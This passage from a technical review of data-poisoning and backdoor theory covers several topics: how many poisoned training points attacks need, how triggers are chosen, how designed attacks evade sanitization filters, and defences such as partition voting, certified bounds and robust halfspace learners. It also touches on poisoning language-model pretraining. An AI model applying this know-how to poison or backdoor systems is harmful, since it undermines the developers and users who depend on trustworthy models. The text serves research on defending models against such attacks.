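The difference can matter. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time and the learner has to find out which side is more likely. The majority of 2,500 tosses is right about 84% of the time, so m is about 2,500 if that is the required probability. For a million tosses, the conjectured limit of n/m is then about 400 poisoned tosses. But about 510,000 of the tosses are heads, and an attacker has to flip about 10,000 of them to change the majority. As the coin gets closer to fair, the ratio of the number actually needed to n/m grows without bound. So n/m is a plausible rule when a few clean examples are enough to determine the answer, but it can be far too pessimistic when the learner has to average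 out noise.

If the conjecture holds for a task, voting over disjoint blocks is the best possible defence up to a constant factor. Each voter is fairly accurate when trained on a block of about m points, and there are n/m voters, so the attacker has to change a constant fraction of n/m votes. Wang and colleagues study a version of this defence called Deep Partition Aggregation. It assigns each training point to a block by a hash, a fixed calculation on that point alone, so inserting a point cannot move other points to different blocks.

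Suppose n = 100,000 and a learner needs 1,000 points to get a certain input right 80% of the time. Then there are 100 blocks, and about 80 of them vote for the right answer. The attacker has to change 30 votes to force a tie, so the defence tolerates 29 poisoned points. If a better learner reaches the same accuracy with 500 points, there are 200 blocks, the vote is 160 to 40, and the defence tolerates 59 poisoned points.

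Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images. They gave the base learners altered copies of the training images, a standard way to get more out of limited data. On CIFAR-10, the learners then matched their earlier accuracy with half as much data, and the number of poisoned points the defence could certifiably tolerate roughly doubled. On GTSRB, they needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the number more than tripled. These results show that data-efficient learners make voting more robust, but the experiments didn't test whether another defence could do better.

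### A game without training data

The share 1/d also appears when the attacker edits the finished model instead of the training data. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the following game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a class of VC dimension d.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from that distribution.
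3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from the class. It must give a different answer from f at x\* but may disagree with f on at most a share q of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and has to work out which.

Here q is a fraction of inputs and ε is a fraction of training points. The attacker in this game needs no poisoned data, and the defender only has to detect the backdoor when a suspicious input arrives.

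With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times qd, or one half, whichever is larger. So the defender wins almost every time if q is much smaller than 1/d. If q is about 1/d, the attacker can use d equally common inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and change the function's answer only at x\*, so that the edited function looks as normal as the original.

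When q is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can use the fact that f\* has to be an unusual member of the class. The defender labels about 1/(5q) random inputs with the function they received, trains a new classifier on them, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. Since the edited function rarely differs from the original, the sample usually misses the changed inputs, and the new classifier tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a vote, as in the proof by Hanneke and colleagues. For d = 1,000 and q = 0.000001, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time.

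The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew x\* before choosing f could start with a function that has an odd exception at x\* and create the backdoor by removing that exception. The defender would then see a normal function when there is a backdoor and an odd one when there isn't.

The general defence takes exponential time, although an efficient version exists for every efficiently learnable class. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that a changed answer on a single input is undetectable in practice. Even near-perfect average agreement with a clean model may therefore not protect a defender with limited computing time.

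### When is n/d a fixed number?

Whether n/d grows with the training set depends on what happens to d:

| Clean points n | Points needed if d stays at 1,000 | Points needed if d grows as n/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The number of poisoned points needed stays fixed only if d grows in proportion to the amount of training data. Developers of large language models often increase model size and training data together, so a fixed number of poisoned documents would be consistent with a poisoned share of 1/d, though it could have other causes.

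A larger model isn't necessarily easier to poison, because the lower bounds assume the hardest distribution for each hypothesis class. If inputs still fall into the same 1,000 kinds and the learner treats all inputs of a kind alike, an attacker has to outvote n/1,000 examples, however many weights the model has. The number of poisoned points needed stays fixed as n grows if the added data are new kinds with about 100 examples each, or if a more flexible learner starts to treat similar inputs as unrelated.

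For one chosen input, we can replace d with the frequency of that input's kind. If a kind makes up a share p of the clean data, it has about pn clean examples, and the attacker needs enough poisoned points to outvote them. Common kinds therefore become safer as the training set grows. A kind that never appears in the clean data has no examples at any n, so collecting more of the same data doesn't protect it.

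## How can a model have low training error and still fail on clean test data?

A model that classifies nearly all of its training points correctly can still do badly on clean test data. The test may use a different loss, in which a few extreme mistakes outweigh thousands of right answers. Or the model may be so flexible that it can fit the clean and poisoned points together in many ways, some of which fail on new inputs.

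### Few mistakes, large losses

In the example with 1,000 unit vectors, 101 copies of the input σ with the label −1 are enough to ruin a learner that minimises hinge loss. A learner that minimises 0-1 loss can keep 999 of the true weights, replace the last one with −1,000 times its true value, and misclassify only the 100 clean copies of one input. Each of these copies has a margin of −1,000 and a hinge loss of 1,001.

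| Classifier | Training error | Mean training hinge loss | Clean test error | Mean clean test hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights σ | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0% | 0 |
| One weight reversed and enlarged | 0.1% | just below 1 | 0.1% | 1.001 |
| All weights −0.001σ | 99.9% | just below 1 | 100% | 1.001 |
| All weights zero | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The classifier with one reversed weight has a higher mean hinge loss on clean test points than the all-zero classifier, which outputs 0 for every point and so has a loss of 1. Scaling all the weights of the reversed-weight classifier by the same positive factor cannot bring its mean loss below 1.

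Whether this is a failure depends on how people use the scores. A spam filter that uses only the sign of the score would be wrong about one message in 1,000. But someone who placed bets in proportion to the scores would win 1 unit on each of 999 inputs and lose 1,000 on the other, for a net loss of 1 unit.

Inferring low error from low hinge loss is safer, because hinge loss is never smaller than 0-1 loss. A model with a mean hinge loss of 0.05 is wrong on at most 5% of points. If that mean is over the clean and poisoned training points together, the error on the clean ones is at most 0.05(1 + ε). Uniform convergence then limits the error on fresh clean points, provided n is much larger than d. But a high hinge loss doesn't imply a high error. The true model makes no mistakes on clean data, yet its mean training hinge loss is 1.01, all of it from poisoned points.

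### Many perfect fits

When d is about as large as n, the uniform convergence bound doesn't rule out any error rate. A linear classifier with d weights can fit any labels on d linearly independent points. If there are at most d clean and poisoned points in total, the learner can usually fit them all. Many classifiers would fit them perfectly, so the training error doesn't show which one the learner has chosen.

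Poison can influence that choice. Suppose each input has one feature that all inputs share and one that is unique to it. In clean data the shared feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the private feature equals 1. The learner chooses the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a margin of at least 1. With 100 clean points, the shared weight is 0.99 and each private weight has size 0.01. A new clean input's private feature never appeared in training, so its weight is zero. The prediction then depends only on the shared feature, and the model is always right.

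Now the attacker adds 11 points with a shared feature of 10 and the label −1. Raising the shared weight slightly from zero would shrink each of the 100 clean private weights by the same amount, but enlarge each of the 11 poisoned ones by ten times as much. The total increase would be 110 times the change in the shared weight, and the total decrease only 100 times, so the shortest solution has a negative shared weight, about −0.008. The model still fits all 111 training points but gets every new input wrong. If the attacker could not make the shared feature larger than 1, they would need 101 points.

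Neural networks often have this much freedom. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that standard image networks easily fit random labels, even when the images were random noise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a similar test on CIFAR-10. As the share of random labels increased, the network's training loss still reached zero, but its test error rose smoothly to 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

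Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, ran experiments closer to the poisoning game. They trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Training error stayed at zero, but test error grew with the number of random labels. The added points therefore led training to a solution that still fit the correct labels perfectly but generalized worse. Random labels are a crude form of poison, so these experiments don't show how few points a deliberate attacker would need.

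### Steering a network to a bad fit

Where training starts can also determine which perfect fit a network reaches. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made copies of each training image with random pixels set to zero, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then continued training on the original images with the correct labels. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

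With plain SGD, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the correct labels but lost up to 40% in test accuracy compared with networks that had started from random weights. The loss disappeared when Liu and colleagues used three common additions to SGD together: random crops and flips of the images (augmentation), a penalty on large weights, and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. For ResNet-18, a widely used image network, the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

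| Training method | Random start | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each addition alone repaired most of the damage, and with any two together, the starting point hardly mattered. Plain SGD seems to fail because it stops at the first perfect fit it finds. From the memorised start, it moved ResNet-18's weights by only 21% of their final length, compared with 95% from a random start.

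The final training set in this experiment contains no poisoned data. An attacker could exploit the effect only by controlling an earlier stage of training, for instance by publishing a pretrained network for others to build on. Even then, the usual additions to SGD would probably undo most of the damage. But the experiment shows that two networks can both fit the same correct labels perfectly and differ by almost 29 percentage points on clean test data.

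### Spare capacity and backdoors

A model can have room for a backdoor even when it has far fewer weights than training points, because it only needs some freedom in how it labels inputs that clean data never contain. Manoj and Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, measure this freedom by memorization capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1. Memorization capacity can be zero and never exceeds the VC dimension.

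In Manoj and Blum's framework, the learner minimises 0-1 loss and some classifier makes no errors on clean data. The attacker takes clean inputs from one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true label, and gives them the opposite label. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if the hypothesis class has a memorization capacity of at least 1 for the triggered inputs, and impossible if the capacity is zero. To make the model misclassify a fraction 1 − α of triggered inputs with probability 1 − δ, the attacker needs at most (d + log(1/δ))/α poisoned points, up to a constant factor. This number doesn't depend on the size of the clean training set, so the poisoned share can be as small as we like if that set is large enough.

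Three cases show what capacity depends on:

- Suppose clean inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Linear classifiers then have a capacity of at least d − s, because the attacker can use a trigger outside the subspace. If d is large enough compared with s, a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know the subspace.
- If clean inputs fill a convex region around the origin, linear classifiers through the origin have no spare capacity. Any tilt of the boundary changes the answer on a set of inputs that clean data sometimes contain.
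- Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The true classifier changes sign s times along it, while the learner allows up to d changes. The capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, although clean data cover the whole interval. Two extra sign changes are enough to create an exception at a single point, which has probability zero.

The unit-vector example also has spare capacity, because the clean data determine the sign of each of the 1,000 weights but not its size. Suppose an attacker adds one copy of an input with σ₁ in position 1, −σ₂/2 in position 2 and 0s elsewhere, labelled −1. The true model's score on this input is 1 − 1/2, so it predicts +1. A 0-1 minimiser can fit the −1 label by making the second weight more than twice as large as the first, which changes none of its answers on clean inputs. But it could never fit the input σ with the label −1 without changing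 a clean answer, because every term of that score is positive when the signs are right.

Limiting the length of a linear classifier's weight vector can expose a backdoor. Let γ be the largest distance any linear classifier can keep between its boundary and every clean point, and suppose the trigger has length at most γ. Some weight vector of length at most 1/γ then gives every clean point a margin of at least 1. Manoj and Blum show that, with enough clean and poisoned points, no weight vector within that limit does the same for the combined training set. A developer who knows γ could treat the failure to find one as a warning.

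A backdoor doesn't contradict uniform convergence. The training set can be large enough to guarantee that the test error is close to the training error, and both can be near zero, but the guarantee covers only inputs from the clean distribution.

### Very wide networks

Spare capacity may also make broad attacks more harmful. In *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer. Their attacker slightly alters the training inputs or flips some labels instead of adding points. They proved that SGD still learns accurate networks if the attack stays within certain limits, the data are separable with a margin γ in a suitable sense, and the width (the number of hidden units) is neither too small nor too large.

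When the attacker alters inputs by a total distance S, the largest width the theorem allows is about n/(γ⁴S²), ignoring logarithms, so doubling S cuts the allowed width to a quarter. This limit exists because the proof's bound on how much altering an input can change the loss grows with the square root of the width.

Wang, Mianjy and Arora trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose steadily with width when the training data was clean, but rose, levelled off and then fell when it was poisoned. They note that their theorem only guarantees good results within a range of widths, so it doesn't prove that excessive width does harm. They also leave open whether greater depth has the same effect.

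### When weights and data grow together

Classical analysis holds the number of weights d fixed while the number of training points n grows, so d/n tends to zero. Recent theory instead lets both grow and keeps their ratio κ = d/n fixed, which better describes models with many weights per training point.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that the ratio affects how fast broad damage grows with the poison share. In its regression model, each input has only one nonzero coordinate, as in the unit-vector example, but the clean inputs vary widely in size. The learner limits how much any one point can contribute. A high limit preserves information from rare, large clean points but also gives each poisoned point more influence, so the learner adjusts the limit to the poison share.

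Suppose κ = 0.1, so each weight has ten training points on average. If one point in 1,000 is poisoned, about 1% of the weights receive a poisoned point. Those weights can change a lot, while the other 99% are unaffected. If κ is instead close to zero, every weight receives some poisoned points, but many clean points dilute their effect, so all the weights change slightly. Squared error is larger for a few large changes than for many small ones with the same total.

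Suppose the probability that a clean input's size variable exceeds t is t^(−q), so large inputs are rarer when q is larger. For a small poison share ε, the increase in clean test loss is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)) if κ is fixed, and to ε^(2−2/q) if κ goes to zero first, the limit of unlimited data. For q = 4, cutting the poison share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of about 22 when κ is fixed and 1,000 when κ goes to zero first. Low poison shares are therefore much more harmful than an analysis with unlimited data would predict.

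Halder and colleagues also trained language models on deliberately corrupted text and compared each one with a clean model of the same design. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so confident mistakes can raise it without limit. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the share of poisoned data. The exponent was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. Their explanation assumes, without proof, that language models resemble the regression model.

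*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to backdoors in linear classifiers. It models the two classes as Gaussian clouds of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. The attacker takes some training points from the negative class, adds a trigger of strength α in direction v, and relabels them +1. The attacker can choose any α for training, but the trigger at test time has a fixed strength, like a sticker of limited size on a road sign.

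A stronger training trigger does less damage to clean accuracy. Without a trigger, the poisoned points are just mislabelled, so they weaken the weights that separate the two classes. With a strong trigger, the model can fit these points by using direction v, and the weights for the ordinary task recover.

The ratio κ determines whether this recovery matters. Training on a limited sample leaves random errors in the weights, which add noise to the score of every test input. Flynn and colleagues call the variance of this noise a noise floor, and it is proportional to κ. If κ is close to zero, weakening all the useful weights by the same factor makes little difference, because the signs of the scores stay the same. When κ is larger, weakening those weights makes the noise more likely to reverse an answer.

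A classifier that distinguishes airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input numbers and about 9,600 training images, so κ is about 0.32. The theory attributes 19.67% of the variance of the scores to the noise floor and nearly all the rest to the useful signal. If poison halved the useful weights and left the noise unchanged, the noise would make up about half of the variance. A classifier that would be 97.7% accurate without noise would be about 96.3% accurate with the original weights and 92% accurate with the halved ones.

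The backdoor is strongest at an intermediate value of α. For squared loss, the model's weight in the trigger direction is approximately Aα/(B + Cα²), where A, B and C don't depend on α. The weight rises at first because a more visible trigger is easier to learn. But a very strong trigger needs only a small weight to produce the right score on the poisoned points, and with such a small weight the weaker test trigger is ineffective. At a given strength, the attack works best in the direction in which clean data vary least, which is also the direction Peinemann and colleagues chose for their single poisoned point.

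Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on the same two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% poison and a 2 × 2-pixel trigger in one corner. Logistic regression followed the theoretical curves closely. ResNet-18, which the theory doesn't cover, showed the same patterns over 25 runs: clean accuracy rose with α, attack success peaked and then fell, and low-variance directions worked best. In the theory, the effects of trigger strength persist when there are more weights than training points. The results hold the poison share fixed, so they don't show how few poisoned points a backdoor needs.

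### What a trusted test set reveals

A developer can detect broad damage with a test set that the attacker has neither altered nor influenced. The model is fixed before the test, so the opinion-poll formula applies regardless of how many weights the model has. In the example with shared and private features, the model has 100% training accuracy but misclassifies every new input, so even ten test points would expose the failure.

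Rare but extreme losses take more data to find. The classifier with one reversed weight fails on one input in 1,000. A test set of 100 points has a 90% chance of missing that input, and the measured hinge loss is then 0, although the true mean is 1.001. With 10,000 test points, the chance of missing it is about 0.005%.

Slight, broad damage is also hard to attribute to poison. Halder and colleagues could isolate the effect because they trained a matching clean model for every poisoned one. A developer with only one model can measure its error but may not know what the error would have been without the attack.

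A clean test set doesn't reveal backdoors, because its inputs don't contain the trigger. In Manoj and Blum's framework, the backdoored classifier can agree with the true one on clean inputs with probability 1, so a larger clean test set would not help. The developer would have to test inputs with the trigger, which usually means guessing what it is. Attacks on one chosen input are nearly as hard to find. If that input makes up one millionth of the clean distribution, a test set of 10,000 points has about a 1% chance of including it.

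Clean accuracy can even mislead a developer comparing models. In the experiments of Flynn and colleagues, strengthening the training trigger increased both clean accuracy and attack success until attack success peaked. Within that range, a developer who chose the poisoned model with the highest clean accuracy would also choose the one with the most effective backdoor.

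## Can a defender recover the protection that 0-1 loss gives?

Under hinge loss, an attacker needs a poison share of about 1/B, where B is the true model's largest loss on a single poisoned point. A defender who cannot minimise 0-1 loss can therefore try to reduce B by discarding training points outside a permitted region, which is called data sanitization.

In the example with 1,000 unit vectors, a filter that admits any input of length 1 or less leaves B at 32.6. With 1,000 poisoned points among 100,000 clean ones, clean training error is then guaranteed only to be at most 33%. A filter that admits only the 1,000 unit vectors reduces B to 2, because the worst remaining point is a clean input with the wrong label. This lowers the bound to 2%, twice the bound for a 0-1 minimiser, but few defenders know exactly enough what clean data look like to build such a filter.

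### Computing a ceiling on the damage

For a learner that filters its data and then minimises hinge loss, Steinhardt and colleagues showed how to calculate a limit on the damage from any attack that passes the filter. The argument has three steps:

1. Hinge loss is never negative, so the learned model's total loss on the clean points is at most its total loss on the clean and poisoned points together.
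2. The learner minimises that combined total, so the total is no higher than it would be for any other model θ.
3. For θ, the εn poisoned points add at most εn times its loss at the worst permitted point.

After dividing by n, the learned model's average loss on clean training points is at most

U(θ) = (average clean loss of θ) + ε × (largest loss of θ at any permitted point).

Every θ gives a valid ceiling, so the defender can search for the θ that gives the lowest one. A model with zero clean loss gives a ceiling of εB, which is the 1/B rule again. A model with smaller weights may give a lower ceiling despite having some clean loss, because its worst-case loss is smaller. Since U is convex, the search doesn't get stuck in a local minimum. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, the lowest ceiling nearly equals the highest training loss an attacker can cause.

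The ceiling also limits test error if the clean training loss is close to the test loss and the filter doesn't discard clean points that matter. The second condition is needed because the calculation includes all the clean points. The limit covers the error rate because hinge loss is never smaller than 0-1 loss. The calculation needs the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage.

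The defense tested combined two filters. One discards points too far from the mean of their class, and the other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class means. Both filters used the true class means, which no real defender would know. The datasets were MNIST-1-7 (images of the digits 1 and 7), Dogfish (images of dogs and fish) and the IMDB reviews.

| Dataset | Clean training points | Input numbers | Poison share | Clean test error | Highest test error under attack |
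|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% |

The certified upper bounds on test error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, far below the 30% bound that the counting argument gives for 0-1 loss at this share of poisoned data. The counting argument covers attacks that put points anywhere, but these filters leave few places where a point can do harm. So a good filter on a favourable dataset can give more protection than 0-1 loss guarantees in the worst case.

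On IMDB, the error rose by 11 percentage points, almost four times the share of poisoned data, even though the filter used the true class means. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge the region the filter accepts without moving the two classes further apart.

### When the poison also shapes the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that already include the poison, so poisoned points can shift the estimates and move the permitted region towards themselves. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish were safe with a poison share of up to 5%. At 30%, the test error reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. The certificate is also weaker, because the search is no longer proven to give a ceiling close to the worst attack.

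In a 2018 follow-up, the same three researchers tested five common kinds of filter, including filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and distance from the class means. The filters stopped every earlier attack the researchers tried, but those attacks weren't designed to get past a filter. Attacks that were designed to do so got past the filters with 3% poison and raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a dataset of spam and legitimate email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

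The filters look for individually unusual points, but an attacker can coordinate many points that each look normal. Discarding the points with the highest loss isn't reliable either, because a poisoned model may fit the poison well. A stronger penalty on large weights can even make matters worse, because it makes a small group of poisoned points harder to fit. In the example with unit vectors, a penalty made the learner reverse every weight instead of just one.

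### Why some datasets resist

The experiments did not explain why similar attacks ruin one dataset and barely affect another. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for the cause by running four leading attacks on linear support vector machines without any filter. They then measured three properties of each dataset along the direction of the clean model's weights:

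- separation, the distance between the means of the two classes
- spread, the standard deviation within the classes
- size, the width of the region where poisoned points may lie

Datasets with a large separation relative to both spread and size were the hardest to poison. The table shows the largest increase in test error, in percentage points, from 3% poison.

| Dataset | Clean test error | Increase | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
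|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Low clean error does not by itself protect against poisoning. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary cut the clean error to 0.2%, but the attack did slightly more damage than before. The Adult dataset has the highest clean error in the table, yet it is among the hardest to poison.

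Suya and colleagues solved a one-dimensional case exactly, and it shows how the three properties work. The two classes are equally common Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and poisoned points must lie between −u and u. The learner chooses a threshold and decides which side of it to call positive. With enough poison, the attacker can make the learner swap the two sides. If the class means are 4σ apart, the swap raises the error from 2.3% to 97.7%. The swap is harder when the class means are further apart and easier when u is larger, because each poisoned point can then have a higher loss.

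An attacker who can't force a swap can only move the threshold. Moving it by σ raises the error from 2.3% to 8.0% when the means are 4σ apart. When they are 8σ apart, the same move raises the error only from 0.003% to 0.07%, because few clean points lie near the threshold.

For other distributions, Suya and colleagues prove that the error under attack is at most the clean model's hinge loss plus ε(1 + size). This is the ceiling U with the clean model as θ and the size of the region replacing that model's worst loss.

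These properties suggest two defences. One is a filter, which can shrink the permitted region but helped only a little on Enron. It raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11, and the error under attack fell from 34.8% to 28.8%. The filter did not change the ratio of separation to spread, which may be what makes Enron vulnerable.

Better features can raise both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from increasingly good image networks. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the damage fell, with a correlation of −0.98 between the damage and each ratio. The networks had been trained on clean data, so this defence requires that the attacker could not tamper with that earlier training.

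The evidence is a correlation across a few real datasets. It also depends on the best attacks known at the time, so a stronger attack might do more damage to the datasets that seem safe.

### Bad models that retraining cannot reach

*Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) derives a minimum share of poisoned data needed to make training produce one particular bad model. This minimum holds for every attack, known or unknown.

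Training can converge to a model w only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned points cancel there. For logistic regression, we only need to check whether each point pulls w longer or shorter. A misclassified point pulls w shorter, and its pull grows without limit as the point moves further onto the wrong side. A correctly classified point with margin m pulls w longer, with a strength of m/(1 + eᵐ) after multiplying by the length of w. This strength is never more than about 0.28, because the loss is almost flat at large margins.

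Suppose the clean points, most of which w misclassifies, pull its weights shorter with an average strength of P on the same scale. The poison must then pull them longer with at least the same total strength, so its share must be at least P/0.28. Squared loss has no such cap, so if inputs and labels are unrestricted, any share above zero can produce any model, which agrees with Hoang's result about a single point.

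In the example with unit vectors, the weights −σ give every clean point a margin of −1. P is then 0.73 and the minimum share is about 2.6, so an attacker would need at least about 263,000 poisoned points to overcome 100,000 clean ones. But the weights −0.01σ make the same predictions and require a minimum of only about 1,800 poisoned points. This minimum approaches zero as the weights shrink further. The threshold therefore protects only against a particular set of weights, and an attacker who only cares about causing wrong predictions can aim for smaller ones.

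A poisoned point needs a margin of about 1.28 to have its full effect, so smaller weights require longer inputs. If inputs are limited to length 1, the required poisoned share in this example never falls below 1/√d, or 3,163 points, however small the weights are. Limiting input length therefore protects against a whole family of models instead of just one.

Lu and colleagues compared their threshold with experiments on image classifiers. They made bad models by directly changing the weights of clean ones, then tried to produce the same models by poisoning the training data. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

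| Classifier and dataset | Loss of the chosen bad model | Threshold share | Loss with 3% poison | Loss with 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 |

These thresholds use the formula for two classes, which matched the experiments better. For ten classes, Lu and colleagues prove a minimum about a quarter as high, or roughly 0.29 for logistic regression. A 10% share of poison is below even that minimum, yet it lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 64 points. Poison that cannot produce the chosen model can still produce one that is nearly as bad, so the threshold is no guide to how much poison is safe.

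Restricting the poisoned inputs had a clearer effect. When Lu and colleagues kept them within the range of the clean data, the drop in accuracy at 10% poison shrank from 64 points to 27. Adding Sever, a filter that discards examples with unusual gradients, reduced it only slightly further, to 25.5.

### Efficient algorithms that come close

Another line of research assumes that clean inputs follow a distribution of a known type and proves guarantees against every attacker. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) cites a result that, under plausible complexity assumptions, every efficient algorithm for learning linear classifiers does little better than guessing on some distribution, even when the malicious share of the data is an arbitrarily small constant.

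Much of this work assumes that the inputs are isotropic and log-concave. A log-concave density has a logarithm that curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak and its tails shrink at least exponentially. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions are log-concave. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, by Awasthi, Balcan and Long, compares its algorithm with earlier results, including two by Klivans, Long and Servedio from 2009. In the table, α is the error the learner has to reach. The formulas leave out constants and, in the first row, a logarithm, so the last column gives only a rough scale.

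| Clean inputs | Algorithm | Malicious noise tolerated | For α = 0.1 and d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | Kearns and Li | α/d | 0.01% |
| Uniform on a sphere | Klivans, Long and Servedio | α²/log(d/α) | 0.1% |
| Isotropic log-concave | Klivans, Long and Servedio | α³/log²(d/α) | 0.001% |
| Isotropic log-concave | Hinge loss, suitably scaled | α²/√d | 0.03% |
| Isotropic log-concave | Awasthi and colleagues | α | 10% |

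The true constant in the last row must be below 1, since no learner can tolerate more than α/(1 + α), or 9.1%. But the formula no longer depends on the dimension, so this efficient algorithm matches the 0-1 minimiser up to a constant factor.

Klivans, Long and Servedio looked for directions in which the data had suspiciously high variance and removed the most extreme points. Awasthi and colleagues combined a similar filter with hinge loss and applied both in stages. After finding a rough boundary, their algorithm uses only the points in a narrow band around it, because the boundaries still under consideration hardly differ outside the band. It rescales the hinge loss to the band's width, learns a slightly better boundary, and then repeats with a narrower band.

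The width of the last band explains the new rate. An attacker can put all the poison in that band, but the band still contains roughly a fraction α of the clean data. With α = 0.01 and a noise rate of 0.001, the band would contain about one poisoned point for every ten clean ones. A constant error rate within the band is enough, because the band is a small part of the distribution. The algorithm therefore only has to withstand a constant share of poison at each stage.

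This result covers only boundaries through the origin and attackers who cannot remove clean points. For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed both restrictions. At a nasty noise rate of η, their algorithm has error at most a constant times η for any linear classifier. It filters the data using the known shape of the Gaussian. If some simple function of the inputs has a larger average square than it would under the Gaussian, the filter discards points where that function is extreme, and most of the discarded points are poisoned. For isotropic log-concave inputs, the same approach gives a weaker error bound of order √η.

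Even the 0-1 minimiser only guarantees an error of about 2η against nasty noise. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), no learner that outputs a fixed classifier can do better on every distribution, but a learner whose classifier makes random choices can reach 1.5η. It is an open problem whether an algorithm with access to a 0-1 minimiser could efficiently reach η.

### Adding a margin

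All these guarantees tolerate less noise as the target error α gets smaller. Shen removed this dependence by assuming both a margin and a known type of distribution. The clean inputs come from at most 64 equally common log-concave clusters, and every clean point lies at least 16 log(2/α)/√d from the boundary. The reweighted hinge loss then reaches any error α at the same constant noise rate.

That constant is 2⁻³², or one bad point in about 4.3 billion. The theorem also requires a large margin, which for α = 0.1 is 48 times the largest standard deviation it allows a cluster in any direction. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants but says the method could not get close to tolerating 50% noise. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the result to classifiers that use only a few of the d input numbers, and needs far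 fewer training points.

A constant rate is consistent with the limit of Kearns and Li, because their proof needs a group of inputs rare enough for the attacker to match with wrong labels. Shen's clusters are too large for this, since each holds at least 1/64 of the clean data. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) proves that with such a margin the two-distribution argument needs at least (1 − η)/η clusters, about 4.3 billion at Shen's noise rate. With enough clusters, the argument applies, and no learner can guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)).

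Li also explains why the method tolerates so little noise. Shen's algorithm weights the training points so that the weighted data do not vary too much in any direction. If this limits the average squared distance along a direction to σ², a share η of poisoned points can lie at a distance of σ/√η and reach that limit by themselves, since η × σ²/η = σ². Their combined pull on the model, averaged over all training points, is √η·σ. At η = 0.0001, this is 0.01σ, a hundred times the pull of the same number of points at distance σ. Li constructs data in which genuine clean clusters lie at the same distance as the poison, so a check on variance alone cannot tell them apart.

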